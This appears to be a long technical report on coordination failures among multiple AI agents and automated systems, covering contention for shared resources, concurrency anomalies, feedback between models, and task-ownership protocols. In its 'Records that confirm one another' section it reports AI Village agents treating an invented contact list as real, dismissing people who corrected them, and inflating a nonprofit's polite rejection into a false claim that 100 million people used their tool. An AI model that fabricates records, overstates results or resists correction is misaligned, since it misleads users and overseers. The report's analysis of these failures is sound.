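An agent's mandate may limit its spending and computing but not its use of people's time. *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026) reports a scenario from James Robinson, head of information security at Netskope, in which an employee reports a suspicious email and six agents contact the same security analyst about it. If each asks one reasonable question that takes five minutes to answer, the answers take half an hour of the analyst's time.

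Robinson was describing a worry about the future, not a recorded incident. He suggested agents detect such collisions, as devices on early Ethernet networks did, and recognise when another agent has already asked for evidence. Khiro Mishra, founder of the security firm Shieldient, recommended giving agents narrower roles. This should reduce duplicated work, but six specialised agents may still ask the same person six different questions.

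*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overload in code review at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

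The company kept pace mainly by using automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human review also became less thorough, with the typical reviewer commenting on about as many changes as before but approving roughly twice as many without comment.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, reversals are a crude measure and can miss defects that surface later or code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually committed to AI, and its developers were using coding tools rather than running a group of separately approved agents. The company's target counted merged pull requests but did not measure whether anyone had read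 them, and the same measurement problem would apply to agents.

An overloaded reviewer can be more dangerous than an overloaded server, because reviewers are often one of the safeguards. Reid and colleagues list, among the failures of multi-agent systems, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. If an organisation approves ten agents on the assumption that a person will check their risky actions, and the same person checks all ten, each new approval makes that assumption less reliable for the other agents.

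### Quotas, reservations, priorities and internal prices

Organisations can allocate a shared resource in several ways, but under each one an agent can follow the rules and still harm other agents.

| Method | What it prevents | What it wastes | How a compliant agent can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota: a maximum amount for each agent | Overcommitment, if the quotas add up to no more than the supply | Capacity that a quiet agent does not use | It uses its whole quota in one burst at the busiest time |
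| Reservation: an advance claim on a particular slot | Last-minute shortages, and deadlock if agents must reserve everything together | Slots that the holder does not use | It reserves more than it needs and cancels late |
| Priority: some work goes first | Delays to the most important work | Partly finished work, if urgent jobs interrupt it | It submits so much high-priority work that others starve |
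| Internal price: a charge against the agent's budget | Low-value use, if the agent's objective counts the cost | Time that staff spend setting prices and budgets | It outbids an agent with a smaller budget but more important work |

Limiting each agent to 50 requests a minute would stop the growing retries at the booking service, because the two agents together could send no more than 100. But if one agent needed 80 and the other only 10, the first would still get only 50, and 40 would go unused. A more flexible rule guarantees each agent 50 and lets it borrow what the other is not using. The busy agent then gets its 80, and the service can return the borrowed capacity within a minute when the other agent needs it. A hospital has to be more careful about lending an operating theatre, because it cannot reclaim one halfway through an operation.

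A quota's time period matters as much as its size. A quota of 3,000 requests an hour allows the same average rate as 50 a minute, but an agent could send all 3,000 in one minute and shut everyone else out. A quota also restricts only what it counts, so an agent with a tight limit on computing could ask staff more questions instead and use up an analyst's day.

Internal prices can also leave out part of the cost. The company that He and colleagues studied did not limit spending on AI coding tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. That spending did not include the reviewers' time. An internal charge for review would have shown this cost to the teams creating it, but it might also have encouraged them to skip reviews.

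Priorities work better alongside a guaranteed minimum for lower-priority agents. The hospital could reserve one of the computer's ten hourly jobs for the research agent, so that its jobs would no longer wait indefinitely. But if ten urgent jobs still arrived every hour, the urgent queue would grow by one job an hour, and the hospital would have to buy more capacity or turn some work away.

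## Shared data: stale reads, overwrites and feedback

Agents can read the same record without using it up. Shared data causes trouble when an agent acts on an outdated copy of a record, overwrites another agent's change, or learns from figures that another system has altered. A record can also be false from the start and gain credibility as agents repeat it.

### Lost updates, stale reads and write skew

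In a lost update, two programs read the same value, each calculates a new value from it, and the second to save erases the first one's change. Suppose the example hospital adds an agent that arranges weekend cover and records overtime in the same log as the staffing agent. The limit is still 40 hours a week.

| Time | Staffing agent | Weekend agent | Total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads a total of 30 hours | | 30 |
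| 10:01 | | Reads a total of 30 hours | 30 |
| 10:02 | Grants 4 hours and saves 34 | | 34 |
| 10:03 | | Grants 6 hours and saves 36 | 36 |

The ward has now used all 40 hours, but the log shows 36, even though neither agent has made an arithmetic mistake. If either agent grants another four, the log will show 40 and the true total will be 44.

*S-Bus* (2026) presents a system for coordinating agents' access to shared data. It reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry and each write replaced the previous one. The agents silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials. The collision was deliberate, so the test shows that nothing in such a setup prevents lost updates, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary work.

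A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. For example, the theatre agent reads at 14:00 that bed 12 is empty. The ward agent puts a patient there at 14:01, and at 14:02 the theatre agent books an operation for someone who will need that bed. The bed list is correct throughout, but the theatre agent is working from an old copy.

An agent can pass on a stale read without changing any data. In a test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket and then revised it, while a second agent read the first version and passed its decision to others. The safeguard checked for changes to what an agent had read only when that agent saved something. The second agent saved nothing, so the safeguard never checked its decision. This happened in three sessions, or 3 per cent of those with an agent that saved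 nothing.

Write skew breaks a rule that covers several records, even though no agent overwrites another's change. Suppose the hospital has two doctors on call and at least one must remain. A leave agent grants time off, and a rest agent sends home doctors who have worked too long. Each agent may release a doctor only if it finds two on call. If both agents check before either acts, they can release different doctors and leave none on call.

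| Time | Leave agent | Rest agent | Doctors on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Reads that two doctors are on call | | 2 |
| 16:01 | | Reads that two doctors are on call | 2 |
| 16:02 | Releases Dr Shah | | 1 |
| 16:03 | | Releases Dr Lee | 0 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, and either agent working alone would have left one doctor on call. The agents changed different entries, so a database that checks only for two changes to the same entry does not detect the conflict. Many joint constraints can be broken this way, including minimum staffing levels and budgets shared by several departments.

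### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a similar sequence of permitted steps, carried out by conventional automation rather than AI agents, disabled part of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the programs removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on.

A program called the DNS Planner regularly made plans that assigned traffic to servers. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, each independently tried to apply the latest plan. Running three copies was meant to keep updates going if one failed, but two of them interfered with each other.

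| What happened | Why the system permitted it |
|---|---|
| The first Enactor began applying a plan to a list of addresses | It had checked that the plan was newer than the one last applied |
| It met unusual delays and kept retrying, while the Planner produced many newer plans | Enactors retried until they had updated every address, and the Planner ran separately |
| The second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere | Its plan was newer too |
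| The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one | It checked the plan's age only once, before starting |
| The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use | Clean-up removed any plan much older than the one that Enactor had just applied |

The deletion left the regional address with no servers behind it. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB was disrupted for almost three hours. Other services had problems until the following afternoon, partly because the system that manages Amazon's rented servers built up a backlog it could not clear until engineers limited incoming work.

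AWS made each change to an address a transaction, which prevented two Enactors from leaving the address with a mixture of two plans. But the age check happened outside that transaction, and its result was out of date by the time the first Enactor used it. Comparing the plans' ages again at the moment of each write would have stopped the overwrite. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and promised to fix the fault before restarting them.

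### Models that change one another's data

Systems can also interfere with each other over months without writing to the same record. Most research on this is about hospital prediction models, which are not agents because they estimate a patient's risk but leave the treatment to doctors.

Suppose that 100 patients a year arrive at the invented hospital with poor kidney readings, and 30 of them die. A model that predicts deaths learns to put such patients' risk at 30 per cent. The hospital then introduces a second model that warns of kidney failure, and doctors who act on its warnings save 15 of the 30. The first model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur. Retraining it on the new records would lower its estimate to 15 per cent, but that figure is right only while doctors keep acting on the second model's warnings. If the hospital then switched off the second model, the retrained first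 model would underestimate the risk by half.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of interference in a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions, which the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* names as Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

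- **Retraining:** a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after the researchers retrained it once on data that its own use had altered. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly clears, so a loss means more false alarms.
- **A later model:** a model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity when the researchers built it after a kidney model had been in use.
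- **Two models at once:** each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

The ranges are wide because the damage in the simulation depends on how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. The simulation shows that models that are useful on their own can degrade one another, but not how much they do so in a working hospital.

Later work has focused on why the damage is hard to see. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In negative feedback, doctors prevent the predicted harm, which makes a useful prediction look wrong. In positive feedback, a prediction helps to bring about its own outcome. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model gives certain transplant patients a 9 per cent chance of survival, but the hospital requires at least 10 per cent before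 it offers an artificial lung. The patients die without the treatment, and the retrained model puts the chances of such patients at zero.

Accuracy figures can therefore mislead about whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients even though they stay accurate after deployment. It also finds that when a model becomes worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign of benefit.

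The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes a correction for negative feedback. Suppose a model sends alerts about 200 patients, of whom 100 would fall ill without extra treatment. Because of the alerts, doctors treat 80 more of the 200, which prevents 40 illnesses. Only 60 patients fall ill, so the alerts appear to be right 30 per cent of the time instead of 50. The correction estimates the number of prevented cases from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients receive it, then adds those cases back.

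In the simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the observed proportion of correct alerts about 65 per cent too low. When something else, such as a second model, prompted the same treatment, the first model's alerts looked less accurate even if they had led to no extra treatment. The correction recovered the true values, but it relies on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and a hospital cannot fully test whether its estimate is good.

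Another approach is to predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to the records of 4 million people in Britain. The risks predicted by the best version closely matched the observed risks, but the method assumes that researchers already know which factors cause which.

### Records that confirm one another

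The hospital models learned the wrong lessons from accurate records. The agents in the AI Village relied on a false record, taking Claude Sonnet's empty file as proof that o3's invented contact list existed.

Reid and colleagues call the result shared-understanding drift. Each agent reasons validly from the information it has, but the group's common records become less accurate. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and the agents resisted correction because of their stored memories and files. Using models from different companies did not prevent the drift, although it may slow it in other cases.

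Summaries can record a guess as fact. Christine Kozobarich, who observed the Village from outside the project, explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent there condenses its recent work into memory after 40 actions. The summary may keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it. She also describes agents who spent a day searching for a document they had invented. They then dismissed people who told them it did not exist, citing logs that showed only that they had searched for it.

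A claim can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat it. When the Village's agents offered nonprofits a tool for checking benefits eligibility, Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

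An agent can become overconfident by counting copies of one report as separate confirmations. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, three independent reports would raise the odds in favour of the claim to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), but three copies of one report would raise them only to 4 to 1. An agent that sees a file, a log and a colleague's message cannot tell which calculation applies unless it knows where each came from.

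The episodes show that the problem can last for days while people are watching. The Village is an observational project with no comparison group, so we can't tell from these episodes how often the problem arises.

### Transactions and version checks

A transaction groups several reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Transactions are serialisable if their combined result is the same as if they had run one at a time, in some order. Serialisable transactions would have prevented the write skew in the on-call example, because the second agent would have found only one doctor on call and refused to release anyone.

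A database can achieve this by locking. The leave agent locks the on-call rota before reading it, and the rest agent has to wait until the leave agent has saved its change. Alternatively, the database can use optimistic concurrency control. Both agents then work without locks, and the database checks before each save whether anything the agent relied on has changed. If it has, the agent must start again.

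A version check is a simple form of optimistic control. Suppose the rota is at version 7 when both agents read it. The leave agent tells the database to release Dr Shah if the rota is still at version 7, so the database makes the change and moves the rota to version 8. The rest agent's instruction also depends on the rota being at version 7, so the database rejects it. The rest agent then reads the rota again and finds only one doctor.

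The version number has to cover everything the decision depends on. If each doctor's entry had its own number, and each agent checked only the entry it was changing, both releases would go through. The database must also do the check and the change as a single step, or another program could act between them, as the second Enactor did.

### Why long-running agents strain these methods

Database transactions finish in microseconds, while language models take seconds to minutes to respond, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers of multi-agent systems to prioritize these problems. An agent that calls a model many times, or waits for a person's reply, can take hours. If it locked the rota for that long, nobody else could change the on-call doctors. A lock that expires after a set time limits the delay, but it may expire while the agent is still working.

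Optimistic control avoids waiting but can waste a lot of work. Suppose an agent needs an hour to plan a new rota, and other agents change the current one at random times, twice an hour on average. The chance that the current rota stays unchanged for the whole hour is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If the agent had to start again after every change, it would need about seven attempts on average.

Researchers disagree about whether agents should lock shared data. *Position* argues that locking blocks other agents for unacceptably long, while *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends it where repeating a model's work would be worse than making other agents wait. Both can be right, because a lock on a record that few agents need does little harm, but a lock on the hospital's only rota could stop most scheduling.

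*CoAgent* (2026) describes the usual ways of avoiding the choice. Developers can run one agent at a time, which gives up the benefit of having several. They can give each agent its own part of the data to change, but an agent that plans as it goes may not know in advance what it will need. They can also give every agent a private copy and merge the copies at the end, which still allows some conflicts. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) combines separate copies with a check for conflicts before an agent's changes take effect.

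A practical compromise is to let an agent plan without a lock and put only the final decision in a short transaction. The rest agent could spend an hour studying doctors' hours, then ask the database to release Dr Lee only if another doctor is still on call. The lock would last for a fraction of a second. This works when the developer can list the conditions that must still hold when the transaction runs, which is harder for a plan that draws on dozens of documents.

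A rule that rejects every plan based on old data would be too strict, because many changes are irrelevant. A corrected phone number on the rota does not affect whether the hospital can spare Dr Lee. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies how precise such checks are. Checking data alone can also be too lenient. If the hospital raised the minimum from one doctor to two while the rest agent was working, the agent's plan would break the new rule even though nobody had changed the rota. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) extends serialisability to evidence, policy and authority.

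A database also cannot undo what happens outside it. If the rest agent emails Dr Lee before the database rejects the release, cancelling the transaction does not recall the email. The system can hold the message until the change has succeeded, unless the agent needs Dr Lee's answer before it can finish. In that case, if the release is rejected, the agent can only send a correction, which may arrive after Dr Lee has left for the airport.

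### Recording sources and checking outside

None of these methods would have exposed the false contact list, because the empty file was the current version and nobody had overwritten it. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared item and on what evidence, and telling agents to give verified items more weight. In the Village, such a record would have shown that Sonnet had made the file itself rather than found it.

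Labels also help with prediction models. Vaid recommended that health systems record the patients whose care a prediction has influenced. Without that record, an analyst retraining a model cannot tell patients who were never in danger from those a warning saved.

Labels help only if agents use them, and Kozobarich found that the Village's agents wrote extensive records but rarely returned to them, even after they could search the project's history. A stronger safeguard is ordinary software that blocks an important action when the only support for it is another agent's unverified record.

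Reid and colleagues also recommend checking facts periodically against a source outside the system. That source must not get its data from the system it is checking. If the hospital's payroll database copies the rota every night, agreement between the two shows only that the copying worked. Phoning Dr Lee would be an independent check, but it takes up a doctor's time, so the hospital would have to reserve it for decisions like leaving a single doctor on call overnight.

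## Tasks with two owners and tasks with none

Agents with accurate records can still fail because nobody has settled which of them should act. A task's owner is the agent the organisation has recorded as responsible for completing it. If a task has two owners, both may do the work, and if it has none, each agent may leave it to the others.

### How a task gets two owners

A task can have two owners when agents' mandates overlap. In the invented hospital, the theatre agent is allowed to order whatever a patient needs to reach an operation on time, and the ward agent is allowed to order whatever a patient needs to leave the ward. Both mandates cover ordering a porter to take the patient from the ward to the theatre, so each agent orders one and two porters arrive. If either agent were tested alone, one porter would arrive, as intended.

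A shared task list prevents this only if an agent can check and claim a task in a single step. Suppose instead that agents look for a task with no name beside it and then write in their own. If two agents look at the same moment, they find the same free task, and the later name replaces the earlier one. The same kind of lost update corrupted the overtime log, but there it affected a total instead of a job.

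A timeout can also create a second owner. If an agent has been silent for ten minutes, the list may give its task to another agent. That is the right decision if the silent agent has crashed, but it duplicates the work if the agent is only slow.

Similar agents also tend to choose the same task. While helping to build a game, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents named their branches (separate copies of the code) "mvp-game-loop". The shared name does not prove that they all did the same work, but it does describe a task, building a first working version of the game's main loop. In another experiment, agents that could talk to one another were each told to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

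Knowing about other agents may not be enough to prevent clashes. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* that simply telling a coding agent that another agent existed did not significantly improve the two agents' joint results.

### Ten agents and ten tasks

Duplication and neglect often occur together. Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, without seeing the others' choices. Each agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing over a given task, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On average, the agents cover about 6.5 tasks and leave 3.5 undone. They cover all ten only about once in 2,756 attempts.

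When there are as many agents as tasks, each extra agent on one task leaves another task with none. Adding agents is an inefficient solution, because it would take 22 to bring the average number of neglected tasks below one, and about 13 of them would be repeating work.

Agents that tend to make the same choice cover fewer tasks than agents that choose at random. If six of the ten agents picked the same task, matching the share that chose the same branch name, and the other four picked at random, the ten would cover only about four tasks on average.

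A task can also fall outside every agent's mandate. In the hospital, the ward agent's mandate might end when a patient goes home, while the clinic agent's begins when a referral arrives. If neither mandate includes sending the referral, the patient never gets a follow-up appointment. A missing referral is harder to notice than duplicated work, which leaves two records, because it leaves no record at all.

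### Harmless, costly and deliberate duplication

Two agents that run the same web search waste very little. If they both write the same long analysis, they may waste hours of computing, and a manager has to reconcile two reports. If they both pay the same invoice, the organisation loses money.

Kleppmann (2016) makes a similar distinction for locks, which stop several programs from doing the same work at once. Some locks exist for efficiency, and if one fails, someone might pay a few extra cents or get the same email twice. Others exist for correctness, and if one fails, a file might be corrupted or a patient might get the wrong dose of a drug. He recommends a simple, approximate lock for efficiency and much stronger protection for correctness.

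Duplication can also be deliberate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MapReduce, a method for running large computations on many machines. MapReduce assigns slow tasks to several machines and uses whichever result arrives first. Somebody has planned for this extra work and decided how to use the results, whereas no such plan exists when two agents accidentally pay the same invoice.

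Repeating a search is most useful when the second search could find what the first missed. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in open-source software. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 flaws. Independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code found 21, using about a quarter as much text. The group found 12 of those 21 but missed the other nine.

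### Atomic claims

An atomic claim checks whether a task is free and takes it in one indivisible step, so only one agent can succeed. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple version that Anthropic published in February 2026. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 shared a code repository, with no agent in charge:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a folder of current tasks.
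2. If two agents try to claim the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, forces the later one to choose another.
3. The successful agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and removes its claim.

According to course slides from UT Austin, any atomic method of claiming a task is enough if the agents also keep their files separate. The course uses the command that creates a folder, which fails if the folder already exists.

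These claims protect a task's name, so they work only if agents give the same task the same name. If one agent claimed "parse_if_statement" and another claimed "if_statement_parser", both claims would succeed. Carlini found that the agents' code often repeated existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

An agent can also stop running while it still holds a claim on a task. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. If a stopped agent's claim never expires, the other agents will treat the task as taken and nobody will finish it.

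### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a claim on a task that expires after a set time unless the owner renews it. If the owner crashes, another agent can take over once the lease expires. But a lease can also expire while a slow owner is still working, so two agents may work on the task at once.

Suppose two copies of the theatre agent, A and B, can both prepare the invented hospital's operating list for the next day. The lease lasts ten minutes.

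| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Saved operating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Takes the lease and reads the draft | | Draft |
| 17:04 | Stalls while it waits for its language model | | Draft |
| 17:10 | Its lease expires while it is stalled | | Draft |
| 17:11 | | Takes the lease and reads the draft | Draft |
| 17:15 | | Saves a list that includes a new emergency patient | B's list |
| 17:18 | Resumes and saves its own list | | A's list, without the emergency patient |

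If A had crashed at 17:04, the lease would have worked as intended. But the lock service cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one, because neither sends it any messages. A longer lease would make overlap less likely, but the hospital would wait longer whenever an agent had crashed.

A could renew its lease every minute while it works. But if a separate program handles the renewals, that program may keep renewing the lease after A gets stuck, and the task will never pass to B.

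Checking its lease just before saving isn't enough to protect A either. Kleppmann points out that a program can stall between the check and the save, and that a network can delay a message after it is sent. GitHub once had network delays of about 90 seconds. AWS's outage involved the same kind of gap, because the first Enactor checked its plan's age before starting and acted on the result much later.

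A fencing token solves this problem. The lock service issues a higher number with each new lease, and the agent includes its number whenever it saves. In Kleppmann's example, the first owner receives 33 and the second receives 34. Once the storage system accepts a change numbered 34, it rejects any change numbered 33. The hospital's database would therefore reject A's list at 17:18, however long A had stalled. The documentation for etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate their work, includes two small programs that reproduce the problem and this solution.

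The database can reject A's changes only after it has received B's higher number. If A resumed at 17:13, before B had saved anything, the database would still accept A's list. B should therefore send its number when it reads the draft, so that the database rejects any later changes from A.

### Idempotency keys

Fencing tokens stop a late owner from changing a record, but they do not prevent it from doing the work twice, and a bank outside the hospital will not check them. For a payment, the hospital needs the action to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Marking a bed as occupied is naturally idempotent. Paying an invoice is not, but an idempotency key can make it so:

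1. The agent derives a key from the task, such as "pay invoice 4417", and sends it with the payment request.
2. The payment service checks whether it has seen the key. If not, it records the key and makes the payment as a single operation, then stores the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

The key prevents a double payment when an agent retries because it never received a confirmation, or when two agents both treat the invoice as theirs. It must identify the task rather than the attempt, because if each agent generated its own random key, the service would treat the requests as separate payments and make both. If a second request has the same key but a different amount, the service should refuse it and alert a person, because the agents have different figures for what the hospital owes.

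Keys have other limits. If a supplier sends the same bill under two invoice numbers, the bill gets two keys. Payment services may also delete old keys to save space, so an agent that retries after a long delay could pay twice.

### The Contract Net Protocol

With claims and leases, agents look for work on a list. Under the Contract Net Protocol, an agent with a task looks for another agent to do it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, illustrated it with a network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic:

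1. **Announcement:** an agent with a task becomes its manager and sends out a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. **Bids:** idle agents that meet the conditions compare the announcements they have received and bid on the task that suits them best.
3. **Award:** the manager compares the bids and awards the task to one or more agents, called contractors. The manager monitors the work, and the contractor carries it out.

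Managers and contractors both help decide who takes a task. In Smith's example, the managers tried to select sensors spread across an area, while each sensor gave priority to a nearby manager. An agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another, and a contractor can divide its task and announce the parts to other agents.

A task announcement may attract no bids because the suitable agents are busy or prefer other tasks, or because no agent can do the work. Announcing the task again may help in the first two cases but not in the third. Smith therefore let a manager ask agents to reply immediately if they were busy, ineligible or more interested in another task. If every agent is ineligible, the manager can relax the eligibility conditions.

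Bids are also binding in Smith's version, so an agent with several bids outstanding may win several tasks and have to queue them. Every task then has an owner, but an urgent task may wait behind less important work.

The Contract Net Protocol is fragile when agents fail. *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments* (Noack, Marsh and Shekh, 2015) compared five protocols in a simulated battle. When the simulation always destroyed the manager after it announced a task, the Contract Net Protocol completed no tasks. A decentralised version, in which all the agents exchange bids and work out the ranking themselves, completed 91 per cent. But with 100 agents, 100 tasks and no failures, the decentralised version needed about 998,000 messages, compared with 20,000 for the original.

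When the simulation destroyed the contractor after the award, none of the five protocols recovered the task. Smith had expected the manager to detect the failure and announce the task again, but the simulated managers did not. Noack and colleagues suggest that the manager hold a new auction after a timeout. This brings back the problem of the slow owner, since the original contractor may still be working. A new auction therefore needs fencing tokens or idempotency keys, just as an expired lease does.

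The protocol also gives each announcement an owner without checking whether two managers have announced the same job. In the hospital, the theatre and ward agents could each announce that a patient needs a porter, and each could make a valid award. If neither made an announcement, no porter would come.

### Dividing the work in advance

Another approach is to assign tasks before the agents start. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time. At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

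Anthropic's developers changed the lead agent's instructions so that it gave each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. They also added rules about how many subagents to use, because early versions had started 50 for simple questions. Under the new rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent, and a direct comparison might need two to four. Anthropic does not report how much duplication fell. The method depends on a lead agent that has information about the whole job, and a group of separately approved agents may not have one.

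Mieczkowski and colleagues compared assigning tasks to agents with letting agents choose their own. Teams of up to five agents running on the same model worked through 20 programming tasks. In the typical run with tasks assigned in advance, the team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent and had four failed tests. When agents chose their own tasks, the team was typically 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and had 19 failed tests. Agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready.

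Letting agents choose their own tasks did help teams cope with slow members, because faster agents could take over unfinished work. But these agents had no clear protocol for choosing, and atomic claims might have prevented some of the failures. The researchers also knew every task and its dependencies before they assigned any work, whereas organisations often do not.

Warnings during the work may come too late. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a planner that gives agents separate files and sets the order in which to merge their work. Across nine scripted scenarios, agents wasted 54 lines of code with no coordination, 49 when the system warned them about overlapping changes, and none with the planner. Muku was testing his own tool, and agents that stay in separate files cannot overwrite one another, so the planner's result is unsurprising. His test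 of whether real agents stay within their assigned files is more informative. All five did, but a test that small cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

Some jobs are also hard to divide. Carlini's agents, which were building a compiler, worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could choose a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using the established compiler GCC for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. Different agents then found different bugs, though he still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

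Assigning tasks in advance covers only the tasks somebody has listed. A register of the hospital's agents and their mandates might not reveal the missing referral, because no entry would mention it. The hospital could instead check for the result it wants. Each night, an ordinary program could list the recently discharged patients who need a follow-up appointment and count how many each has. A count of zero would reveal a task nobody had done, and a count of two would reveal a duplicate, whichever agents were responsible.

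## Outputs that are each correct but cannot both be used

Even if every task has exactly one owner, the agents may produce code, plans or instructions that nobody can use together.

### Three levels of incompatibility

Outputs can be incompatible at three levels. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What goes wrong | When it becomes visible | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
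| Overlap | Two outputs change the same item | When someone combines them | Two agents rewrite the same paragraph of a discharge letter |
| Hidden mismatch | The outputs combine cleanly but fail in use | When someone uses the result | A new form records weight in kilograms, while a new dosing sheet expects pounds |
| Incompatible instructions | No course of action obeys both | When the recipient tries to act | A nurse receives instructions to be in two rooms at seven o'clock |

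A program can find overlaps by comparing both outputs with the original, without interpreting either. Some overlaps are false alarms, such as when two agents indent the same line differently.

Some mismatches are harder to find because they appear only after the changes are combined. Suppose the hospital's booking software has a function called "free_beds" that counts empty beds. One coding agent renames it "available_beds" and updates every line that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a discharge page that calls "free_beds". Both changes pass their tests, because the first agent's copy of the code has no discharge page and the second agent's copy still has the old name. Git compares lines of text, and the agents changed different lines, so it merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. The discharge page then fails when someone opens it.

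A hidden mismatch may produce no error message. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which is a temporary copy of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the cache whenever a price changes. A second agent, which cannot see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. If this new function lowers a cached price from 100 to 80, the merged program keeps showing 100.

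To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues counted only tests that passed with each change alone and failed with both together. They altered 12 functions in Django, a web framework, while an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, even though the text merged without conflicts. But when agents redid 417 pairs of changes from Django's history, only one of 834 runs failed. The researchers suggest that developers and reviewers had already made the historical changes compatible. The first experiment tested what happens when an agent works from outdated information, but neither experiment measured how often that happens among agents whose work nobody has reviewed yet.

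### Telephone features

Telephone engineers faced the same problem decades earlier and called it feature interaction. Suppose Alice's line blocks calls to a certain number, and Bob's line forwards his calls to that number. When Alice calls Bob, the exchange checks the number she dialled, allows the call and forwards it to the blocked number. Both features work as described, but together they defeat the block.

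Other features required the exchange to do incompatible things. If Bob is already on the phone when a second call arrives, call waiting should play a tone so that he can answer the new call, while forwarding on busy should send the caller elsewhere. The exchange cannot do both, so engineers had to decide which feature took priority.

Each new feature could interact with all the existing ones, so engineers looked for ways to detect interactions automatically.

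### CooperBench

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested whether two coding agents can produce compatible work. Their benchmark, which they released in January 2026, has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has three stages:

1. Two agents receive separate copies of the same code and a description of one feature each. They cannot see each other's copy or description, but they can exchange messages at any time.
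2. When both have finished, a program merges their changes. If the ordinary merge does not work, the program tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model to clear up trivial conflicts.
3. The merged code must pass the tests for both features.

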